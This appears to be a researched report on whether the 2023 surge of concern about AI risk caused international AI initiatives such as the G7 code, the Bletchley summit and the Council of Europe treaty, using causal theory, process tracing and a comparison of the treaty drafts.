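# Which international AI initiatives of 2023 were caused by that year's surge of concern about AI risk?

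## The initiatives and what changed in 2023

International AI governance consists of the treaties, principles, forums and expert bodies through which governments try to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Several of its best-known events fell within two weeks in the autumn of 2023. On 26 October António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced an advisory body on AI. On 30 October the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 8 November the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, amended its AI Principles. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI.

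These events followed a year of unusual alarm about AI. OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next months prominent scientists and executives warned in public that AI might cause a catastrophe. In this report, "the surge" means the rise in public and government attention to AI risk between that release and the end of 2023. Officials had started work on some of the initiatives in the paragraph above as early as 2018, so the surge cannot have prompted all of them.

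### Who the organisations are

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Governments can negotiate treaties there, and a treaty binds only the parties that ratify it. Non-member states can also take part. By the Council's count, eleven of them helped negotiate its AI treaty, including the United States, Japan and Argentina.

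The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Its governing council can adopt Decisions, which bind members, and non-binding Recommendations such as the AI Principles. A government that adheres to the principles makes a political commitment to do its best to carry them out, according to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

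Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI to bring experts together for research and pilot projects, as the OECD (2020) explained when it agreed to host the secretariat. It makes no rules. It joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, in a partnership that the OECD put at 44 member countries. To join now, a country must adhere to the AI Principles and pay 20,000 euros a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

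The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and the country that holds the yearly presidency runs the meetings. Leaders and ministers can issue joint statements and assign work to officials, but their statements do not legally bind states or companies.

The UN Secretary-General heads the organisation's staff and can appoint experts, commission reports and put proposals to its 193 member states, but cannot make rules for them. Governments therefore decide how much weight to give an advisory body's report.

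The British government chose the subject and guests of the Bletchley summit, which had no standing organisation behind it. The declaration was agreed to by 28 countries and the European Union.

### Treaties and soft law

Only the Council of Europe's work led to a treaty. The others produced advice, research or soft law, meaning principles, codes and declarations that states or companies adopt without legal obligation.

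A text's legal force is a poor guide to how much it requires. Parties to the AI treaty must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the Council of Europe (2024) accepted in its official commentary that existing laws, or even administrative guidance, may be enough. Governments can also choose how to treat private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" (declarations in Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

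The G7 code has no legal force, but it is much more specific. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop that Google organised with two American universities, counts eleven actions in the code that developers should take. For example, developers should publish what their advanced systems can and cannot do, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Some companies took up the code voluntarily, including Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which declared its support in November 2023.

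The treaty has also not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 it had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026.

Treaties are also slow. Foreign ministers agreed to explore a legal framework for AI on 17 May 2019, and the Council of Europe adopted the treaty exactly five years later. The G7 took a little over five months to go from launching its process to finishing its code of conduct. A slow process may well start before there is any great excitement about AI and become public during it.

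### When each initiative began

The OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership form one case but have separate rows because their histories are separate. "First proposal" means the earliest point when officials put forward the initiative or its direct forerunner. "Formal mandate" means an instruction or decision from whoever had the authority to order the work. "Public launch" means the date when the text was published or the body began operating publicly.

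| Initiative | First proposal | Formal mandate | Public launch | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | 17 May 2019: foreign ministers agree to explore a legal framework | 30 June 2022: ministers' committee orders a binding text | 5 September 2024: treaty opens for signature | Framework Convention on AI, adopted 17 May 2024 |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2018: OECD committee agrees to form an expert group | May 2018: same decision | 22 May 2019: OECD Council adopts the Principles | Recommendation of 2019; revisions of 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 |
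| Global Partnership on AI | 7 June 2018: Canada and France propose an International Panel on AI | 6 December 2018: Canada and France announce the panel's mandate | 15 June 2020 | Research and pilot projects |
| UN advisory body | June 2020: Secretary-General proposes an advisory body on AI | None from member states; the Secretary-General acts on his own authority | 26 October 2023 | Interim report, December 2023; final report, September 2024 |
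| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 30 April 2023: digital ministers plan talks on generative AI | 20 May 2023: leaders instruct ministers to set up the process | 20 May 2023 | Guiding principles and code of conduct, 30 October 2023 |
| Bletchley summit | 7 June 2023: British government announces a summit | None beyond the host government's decision | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 |

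The start of the Council of Europe treaty can defensibly be dated to 2019, 2022 or 2024, and the treaty's row has no date from 2023. The Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence expert committee to explore the development of a legal framework* reported that the organisation set up a committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible, after ministers met in Helsinki in 2019. The order to draft a binding instrument came on 30 June 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, an entry in a database that tracks digital regulation. That was five months before ChatGPT's public release. The signing ceremony took place in 2024, nearly two years after the release.

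The G7 was discussing AI bodies five years before its Hiroshima summit. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of Canada and France, first proposed the Global Partnership as an International Panel on AI. It would serve as "a global point of reference" for research results and good practice, in the words of the proposal from the Prime Minister of Canada. They announced it just before the 2018 G7 summit, and Canadian and French ministers presented the mandate at a G7 conference that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

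In the UN row, the advisory body was proposed more than three years before it launched, and ChatGPT was released in between. Whether the body predates the surge or belongs near its height therefore depends on whether it is dated by its proposal or its launch.

The two bottom rows have nothing earlier than April 2023, but the texts they cover had precedents. The G7 code explicitly builds on the OECD's Principles. Christodorescu and colleagues compared the general concerns in the Bletchley Declaration, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, with earlier international agreements. They found that governments had already emphasised all of them except manipulated or deceptive AI-made content.

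Some of the first-proposal dates are matters of judgement. The OECD's row could start with its 2016 forum on AI or its 2017 conference, but the May 2018 decision was the first to point towards an agreed set of principles.

### The surge, in order

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked the public for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. It acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and sometimes responded to harmful instructions. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an existing model, which finished training in early 2022. What was new was that anyone could type a question and get a fluent reply.

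OpenAI's staff did not foresee how quickly people would take up ChatGPT. According to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted, some of them bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. The Future of Life Institute then issued an open letter, dated 22 March, which made the news a week later. By then more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the institute, a non-profit that Fortune (2023) described as among the most vocal advocates of AI regulation.

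The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also asked policymakers for dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

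The Institute clarified within days, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), that the pause would not affect other research or products already on the market. Many people had taken the letter for a demand to halt AI altogether. The signatories did not ask for a treaty, a summit or a new international body, and they cited the OECD AI Principles of 2019 as a precedent for strict safety requirements.

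The starkest warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta.

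The sentence contains no policy. Its organisers kept it short to help people who found it hard to voice such worries do so and "open up discussion", according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The request for governments to act together appeared instead in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the risk would require global action and cited cooperation on nuclear war as the model. The G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima process ten days before the statement, and the British government announced its summit eight days after it.

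### Two sources of concern

The surge had two parts. The product shock came from people using or seeing ChatGPT and similar systems. The catastrophic-risk warnings were public statements that AI might cause mass harm or human extinction. Officials moved by the product shock would probably worry about privacy, fake images, copyright or jobs. Italy's data protection authority acted on concerns of this kind, not on fear of extinction, when it ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. Officials moved by the warnings would focus instead on the most powerful models, including ones not yet built, and on what might happen if their makers lost control of them.

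Each concern has its own term. Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The OECD's amendment of November 2023 was partly meant to make clear that its Principles cover such systems. Frontier AI is the term used at Bletchley for the most capable general-purpose models. A model can be both, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

In practice the two parts are hard to separate. The pause letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and a loss of control over civilisation in the same paragraph, and its threshold for a pause was a commercial product. The G7 code covers both labels for AI-generated content and the danger that a system might copy itself.

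It is similarly difficult to identify what caused the activity in the US Congress. Christodorescu and colleagues reported that within a year of ChatGPT's release, members had held more than a dozen hearings on AI and introduced more than 50 bills. They wrote that the popularity of generative AI shifted policymakers' attention from harms in the use of AI to risks from the models' capabilities. That may be right, but the same legislators heard warnings about those capabilities in the same months, and the effects of the two influences can't be separated by counting hearings and bills.

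Which international initiatives in the table would be different if the surge had never happened? An initiative might not exist, might have launched years later, or might have kept the same dates but produced a text on another subject.

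## What it means to say the surge caused an initiative

To say that the surge caused an initiative is to make a claim about what would have happened in 2023 without the surge, which nobody can observe. Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened under other conditions a counterfactual. David Lewis wrote in the 1973 paper that set out the best-known counterfactual theory of causation that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it.

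The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) also describes Lewis's rule for choosing which imaginary world to compare with the real one. We keep the past as it was until just before the supposed cause, remove the cause with the smallest possible change, and let events run on from there. Applied to the surge, the rule leaves in place everything that existed in November 2022. OpenAI has still trained the model behind ChatGPT, the OECD has still adopted its Principles, and the Council of Europe's ministers have still ordered a treaty. The only change is that the public and governments pay no more attention to AI risk in 2023 than they did the year before.

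Progress in language models may have produced both the surge and some of the work in government offices. If so, imagining 2023 without the surge means keeping that progress, along with whatever work that progress prompted. Lewis ruled out the inference that without the surge AI must have been less capable, so governments would have had less reason to act, because it reasons from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another effect.

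Government decisions also depend partly on chance, so a cause need not have been necessary. Lewis later allowed that one event causes another if the second would have been much less likely without the first. A government might have had a one in ten chance of holding an AI summit in a quiet year and a one in two chance during the surge. The surge would then be a cause of the summit, even though the summit might have happened without it.

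### Five questions in one

"Would it have happened anyway?" combines several questions that can have different answers:

- Would the initiative have existed at all?
- When would it have started or finished?
- What would its text or mandate have contained?
- Would it have taken the same form, such as a treaty, a voluntary code, an expert body or a meeting?
- Which governments, companies and experts would have taken part?

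An example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows why we need to ask separately whether the surge caused an initiative to exist and whether it affected the timing. Heavy rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Likewise, if the surge led the UN to set up a body a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the surge caused the early start but not the body.

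Some philosophers treat the comparison with an alternative as part of the causal claim itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. The theft caused her illness if the alternative was leaving the shop with nothing, but not if the alternative was paying for the cake. Likewise, "The surge caused the G7 code" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the alternative was no code, a later code or a code about something else.

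The surge can therefore explain an initiative's date even when its content is older. For example, a ministry might draft AI principles in 2021, shelve them, and publish them unchanged in June 2023 because reporters keep asking about ChatGPT. The surge can also change an initiative's content without changing its date, as when a committee that was always due to report in 2023 meets its deadline but adds a chapter on chatbots.

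### Why "after" does not show "because"

China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for a family of technologies that includes generative AI, on 25 November 2022. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* points out that this was five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the Chinese regulator had issued the same rules two weeks later, many timelines would probably list them as an early response to ChatGPT.

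Such coincidences are likely when many governments are already working on AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff analysed 63 strategic AI policy documents that the US federal government alone produced from 2016 to 2020, and found minimal attention in them to dramatic events or statistics that pointed to social and ethical problems. Officials evidently did not need public alarm to write AI policy, and some of what they had begun was bound to come out in 2023.

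An early start doesn't rule out influence either. Negotiators who began in 2019 could still have rewritten a chapter in 2023. Dates can settle whether the surge caused work to begin, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affected the final text.

### When more than one cause would have been enough

Suppose alarm about AI leads one government to hold a summit in November. A second government, which wants to promote its technology industry, had planned its own summit for the following spring and now cancels it. Without the alarm, the second government would have held its summit, so on the simple test the alarm made no difference to whether a summit took place, even though it plainly produced the November one.

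Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another would have. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first shoot. Lewis identified the cause by following the chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depended on the first assassin, while no such chain connects the second assassin to the death.

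That answer fails in a slightly different case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Even with Suzy's rock in mid-air, the bottle's fate did not depend on it, because Billy's rock was on its way. A newer method writes the story as equations, in which 1 means that something happens and 0 that it does not:

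- Suzy's hit = Suzy's throw
- Billy's hit = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, otherwise 0
- Bottle breaks = 1 if either rock hits, otherwise 0

If we set Suzy's throw to 0, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's hit becomes 1. But if we also hold Billy's hit at its actual value, 0, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. By the same test, Billy's throw does not count as a cause, because with Suzy's hit held at 1, the bottle breaks whether Billy throws or not.

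For the two summits, this means holding fixed the fact that the spring summit never took place and asking whether the November one would have happened without the alarm. It would not have. So the alarm produced the November summit, but it is also true that the world would have had an AI summit anyway. The second fact matters more to anyone who wants to know how much public alarm achieved.

In overdetermination, by contrast, two sufficient causes both take full effect, as when both rocks hit the bottle together. Removing just one would not prevent the effect. Lewis thought people had no clear intuitions about such cases, and Hitchcock (2007) judged none of the many proposed solutions to pre-emption and overdetermination "entirely satisfactory". If an initiative was overdetermined, it is sensible to name both causes and accept that it would have existed with either one alone, though either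 might still have affected its date or wording.

A related puzzle applies to the two parts of the surge, the product shock and the catastrophic-risk warnings. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They are obeying the major, who has the higher rank, but their movement doesn't show this. Lewis suggested imagining a change to one order at a time. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Officials in 2023 heard about fake images and about extinction in the same months, so the best evidence of which concern moved them is in the details of what they wrote, especially provisions that would make little sense as a response to the other.

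### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in the 1980s, gave a more practical account of how alarm turns into policy. He described three "streams" that flow largely independently: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including who holds office and what officials believe the public wants. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams.

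Policy proposals often exist before the problems they are attached to. Advocates may develop one and then wait for a suitable problem, as the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes. If such a problem opened a policy window, or an opportunity to get proposals adopted, in 2023, it would produce initiatives that date from that year but have older content. Most windows close before anyone can exploit them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Organisations worried about frontier AI saw one open after ChatGPT's release and worked hard to use it, but Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that it was looking too small for their ambitions.

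Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition of a potential focusing event. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill fits this definition well. It broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *During Disaster* concludes that even COVID-19 does not fit, because it spread gradually, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts.

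Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls the launch a focusing event, and adds that it worked as a media event, "carefully staged" to attract attention. OpenAI's own staff had low expectations for the launch, which is hard to reconcile with careful staging. The launch only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and officials learned of it when everyone else did, but there had been no disaster, and the harms it suggested were not confined to one place or group.

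Kingdon's category of symbols may suit ChatGPT better. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive imaging machine that came to stand for rising health costs. It caught on because people were already vaguely aware of the problem, and it reinforced their concern. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a draft paper, proposes keeping symbols separate from events. It adds that even true focusing events do not create policies by themselves, though they can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. If ChatGPT worked in a similar way, the surge is more likely to have changed the timing and emphasis of existing work than to have produced initiatives from nothing.

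### Continued, revised, revived, adapted or created

Five labels describe how an initiative of 2023 relates to what came before it.

| Relation | What existed before the surge | Observable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Unfinished work with a settled timetable and main content | Earlier instructions or drafts that match the final text; a schedule that the surge did not change |
| Revised | A finished text or a working body | An amendment or reorganisation dated during or after the surge |
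| Revived | A proposal that nobody had carried out | An earlier document describing the proposal; a period of little progress; a fresh decision in 2023 |
| Adapted | Forums, officials and principles, but no process on this subject | A first mandate on the new subject, given to people who already worked together |
| Created | No international antecedent of the same kind | A new host, guest list and agenda, with no earlier proposal for such an initiative |

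The label "revised" is easy to confuse with "continued" and "revived". Continued work was unfinished when the surge began, whereas a revision changes something that was already complete or operating. An initiative was revised rather than revived if someone could have cited the text or attended the body's meetings in early November 2022. If there was only a plan at that point, the initiative was revived.

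An initiative counts as revived only if someone had already proposed that particular thing. General discussions of AI among officials who had met for years are not such a proposal, so a new process that those officials ran in 2023 counts as adapted. Whether an initiative was adapted or created depends on how much its organisers had to assemble. An existing forum supplies members, a calendar and officials who know each other, while the organisers of a created initiative have to find their own participants. A created initiative may still contain old ideas, because "created" refers to the kind of initiative and not to every sentence in its text.

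The labels describe how an initiative relates to earlier work, which does not establish its cause. Officials may revise a text because a review was due, and a minister may create a summit out of personal ambition. But an initiative's history does limit what effect the surge could have had. The surge cannot have caused a continued initiative to exist, and it could have mattered most where nothing similar came before.

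### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to test explanations of a single case against evidence from within that case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence by what it can prove. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing one does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only somewhat.

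Collier illustrates smoking-gun and hoop tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put curry on the menu. This clue is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the household, and a hoop test that the main suspect, an outsider, fails.

The surge can have caused an initiative to exist only if the decision to start it came after 30 November 2022. The Council of Europe's treaty negotiations fail this test because its ministers ordered a binding text in June 2022. The surge may still have changed the treaty's content, but that claim needs a different test.

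A smoking gun might be an internal paper from spring 2023 in which officials who had previously seen no need for a summit recommend one because of the recent warnings. Governments seldom publish such papers, so not finding one proves little. Collier also recommends looking for side effects that an explanation predicts. A truly alarmed government would probably have hired AI specialists or moved money at home, as well as making announcements abroad.

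When the facts behind these tests are in real doubt, Mahoney explains, both kinds become "straws in the wind", which count for or against an explanation without settling the matter. For example, an initiative first mentioned publicly in April 2023 might still fail the date test, because officials may have been planning it privately since the previous summer.

### What a leader's stated reason is worth

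The most direct evidence is often a leader's own explanation, but leaders have motives to cite whatever is in the news. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X itself. The reader then asks how likely the person would be to say X under each explanation. In their example, an adviser says that a president's public appeal persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser would have good reason to say the same thing if the president's staff had instead bribed members of Congress.

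Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Odds compare the probabilities of two explanations, and the rule updates them with each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under explanation 1 ÷ probability of the evidence under explanation 2)

Suppose a prime minister announces an AI summit in mid-2023 and says that recent warnings prompted it. One explanation is that the summit would not have happened without the surge. Another is that the prime minister wanted to host a prestigious technology meeting and would have held one on AI regardless. Before the announcement, an observer gives the first explanation a 40 per cent chance and the second 60 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. These numbers are invented.

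If the surge was the reason for the summit, there is a 90 per cent chance that the prime minister would say so. If the reason was prestige, there is still a 60 per cent chance that the prime minister would mention the warnings, since they are in every newspaper and make the summit sound responsible. The speech is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the surge was the reason (90/60). Multiplying the observer's earlier odds of 2 to 3 by 1.5 gives even odds, so the observer's belief that the surge was the reason rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

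| Evidence | Probability if the surge was the reason | Probability if prestige was the reason | Ratio | Belief in the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, allowing for the leader's motives | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 40% → 50% |
| Speech, taken almost at face value | 90% | 5% | 18 | 40% → 92% |
| After the first row, a frank internal memo turns up | 30% | 3% | 10 | 50% → 91% |
| After the first row, no memo turns up | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 50% → 42% |

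The observer who takes the speech almost at face value ends up 92 per cent confident, and the difference is due entirely to how likely each observer thinks a prestige-seeker would be to cite the warnings. The memo is a smoking gun because finding it would raise an observer's confidence by 41 points, while failing to find it would lower it by only 8.

A leader who has given a reason once will probably give it again, whether or not it is true, so ten speeches giving the same reason are little better evidence than one. The memo would be much weaker evidence if aides wrote it after the speech to justify what the prime minister had said.

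Fairfield and Charman caution that assigning such probabilities always involves some arbitrariness. Doing so still helps locate a disagreement, since two people who draw opposite conclusions from a speech may differ over just one of these probabilities. Fairfield and Charman also suggest dividing leaders' mixed motives into grades, such as "mostly the surge" or "both about equally".

### The rival causes

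The calculation would come out differently if the rival explanation were something other than prestige. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker if that person is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. For the same reason, "something other than the surge" is too vague to test. Four specific rival explanations could apply to any of the initiatives.

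Scheduled reviews and deadlines are the easiest explanations to check. Policy windows sometimes open predictably, as the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* notes, and international organisations work to set schedules. The G7 meets every year and needs something to announce each time. An order written before the surge to review a text by a certain date would explain when the text was revised, but not necessarily what the revisers changed.

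A host's wish for prestige is harder to establish because few governments admit to it. Signs include rushing to announce an initiative before its agenda is ready and heavily publicizing the host's own technology industry. Prestige and the surge can also both be causes, since a leader may hold a summit for prestige and choose AI as its topic because the surge has made it prominent.

Competition between states could produce similar behaviour. Governments may start a process so that a rival does not write the rules first, or to avoid being left out of someone else's. If this was the cause, announcements should closely follow those of competitors, and governments should choose members more for their alliances than for their expertise. The surge may have intensified this competition, but governments were competing over AI well before ChatGPT.

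The last rival explanation is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators were still negotiating it throughout 2023. Other organisations therefore had a reason to settle their definitions and principles that year, even without alarm about AI risk. Shared wording, or meetings timed around the EU's negotiations, would be evidence for this explanation. The Act is not fully independent of the surge, however, because the European Parliament added rules for generative AI to its version in 2023. A provision that another organisation borrowed from those rules could be partly an indirect result of ChatGPT.

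## Continued: the Council of Europe treaty

The surge came too late to have started the Council of Europe's AI treaty. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the negotiators already had a complete first draft. But most of the negotiation took place in 2023, so the surge could still have changed the timetable or the content.

### From Helsinki to a first draft

The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, takes the Council of Europe's main decisions. In September 2019, after the Helsinki meeting, it assigned the feasibility study to a new Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which published the study in December 2020. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that CAHAI compared two kinds of treaty in the study.

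An ordinary convention contains concrete obligations and can give rights directly to people and companies, while a framework convention commits states to broad principles and leaves them considerable freedom in how to apply these. CAHAI saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules for AI might be premature or hold back innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general ones. The Council of Europe has seldom used framework conventions.

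The ministers then created the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to negotiate the text between 2022 and 2024. On 30 June 2022 they told it to "proceed speedily" with a binding instrument, according to a decision of the Council of the EU, where ministers from EU member states meet. The chair's first version, known as the zero draft, is dated the same day.

Much of the final treaty is already recognisable in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It would have required states to protect equality and privacy, make someone accountable for unlawful harm, assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions. The dangers in its preamble included mass surveillance, discrimination, distorted information and interference in elections. The brackets in the title show that the chair had not yet settled on a framework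 convention. They were gone by July 2023, but the idea of a framework convention dated from CAHAI's study.

The European Union also prepared for the talks before the surge. On 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT appeared, its governments authorised negotiations on the EU's behalf.

### A deadline that slipped

The meeting dates alone could suggest that the surge produced the treaty. CAI met twice in 2022 and six times in 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Its sixth meeting opened on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI.

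But CAI had planned to do most of its work in 2023 anyway. *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a report by the business organisation ICC Sweden on the September 2022 session, gives November 2023 as the deadline for drafting. The zero draft fits that schedule. In its line for the place and date of signing, the chair had already tentatively entered 2024, with the last digit in brackets, and governments did sign the treaty that year.

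The drafting ran late, though. In April, *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), by Global Partners Digital, one of CAI's observer organisations, described completion by the end of the year as "ambitious". CAI approved the text in March 2024, four months after its deadline, and the ministers adopted it in May. The committee had probably given up on the November 2023 deadline well beforehand, since on 2 June 2023 it asked its secretariat to arrange informal drafting sessions through to December to look for solutions to the remaining issues.

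Work on the treaty fell behind schedule, so any speed-up from the surge was too small to prevent a delay. The delay is strong evidence against the idea that public alarm pushed governments into finishing early. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the talks would have continued into 2025 without the alarm, because the deadline was tight and dozens of governments had to agree.

The surge may even have slowed the committee down by giving it more to consider. In November 2023, for example, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The committee then replaced the quite different definition in its July draft with one based on the OECD's.

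The EU AI Act is a more specific explanation for the delay. CAI approved the treaty at its meeting of 11–14 March 2024, and the European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March. The EU later decided to carry out the treaty through the Act and its other existing laws. The EU therefore had good reason to avoid settling the treaty's wording while the Act was still changing, though it is not publicly known whether its negotiators asked for more time.

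### What changed between the drafts

Four successive drafts are now public. The chair had marked the zero draft restricted, but Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published it alongside its article *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2023, CAI itself released the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in July and the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in December.

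| | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject" | Defined | Defined | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Private companies in the article on scope | Covered explicitly | Covered explicitly | Not mentioned | Three rival versions | States choose how to address the risks |
| Option of dealing with a human instead of an AI system | Included | Included | Included | Absent | Absent |
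| Generated content in the definition of AI | Absent | One of 13 functions | Named first | Included | Included |
| Measures to identify AI-generated content | Absent | Absent | Absent | In brackets | Included |

The largest changes came between January and July 2023. In the zero draft, an "AI provider" was anyone who developed a system, an "AI user" was anyone who used one under their own authority, and an "AI subject" was a person or organisation whose rights its decisions affected. These terms allowed the chair to assign duties to companies and rights to individuals. For instance, the subject of a decision that relied heavily on AI would have had a right to human review. The July draft contained none of these terms, and its article on scope no longer mentioned private companies.

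The July draft does not prove that governments had agreed to any of this. The articles on scope and on the definition of AI both have an asterisk, which marks proposals by the chair and secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed. The chair and secretariat wrote these proposals after governments had gone through the previous draft together, so the changes may well reflect what governments said. But governments were still arguing about scope in December.

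Other protections became weaker. The zero draft would have banned social scoring that led to certain kinds of unfair treatment, and public authorities' use of AI with biometric data to identify people or infer their emotions. The July draft named no banned practices. Until that summer, the drafts gave people a right to know they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of a human instead. By December, the draft only required states to make sure people were notified. If worry about chatbots had driven the negotiations, this is one of the provisions governments would most likely have strengthened.

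The treaty's provision on moratoria was not a result of the surge. It requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The zero draft, which predates the pause letter of March 2023 by nine months, was stricter, since it would have obliged states to make moratoria and bans legally possible. The letter also concerned the training of powerful models, whereas the treaty concerns particular uses.

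### The dispute over private companies

In December 2023 governments were considering three versions of the article on scope. One covered AI systems in general, without distinguishing public from private. Another covered public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. The third covered everyone but let states address the risks from private companies gradually.

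The final treaty is closest to the version that centres on public authorities. It applies in full to them and to companies acting on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's own rules, as Norway chose to do, or by taking other measures, as Ukraine did. Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. But states must still regulate private companies, and Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two ways of doing so.

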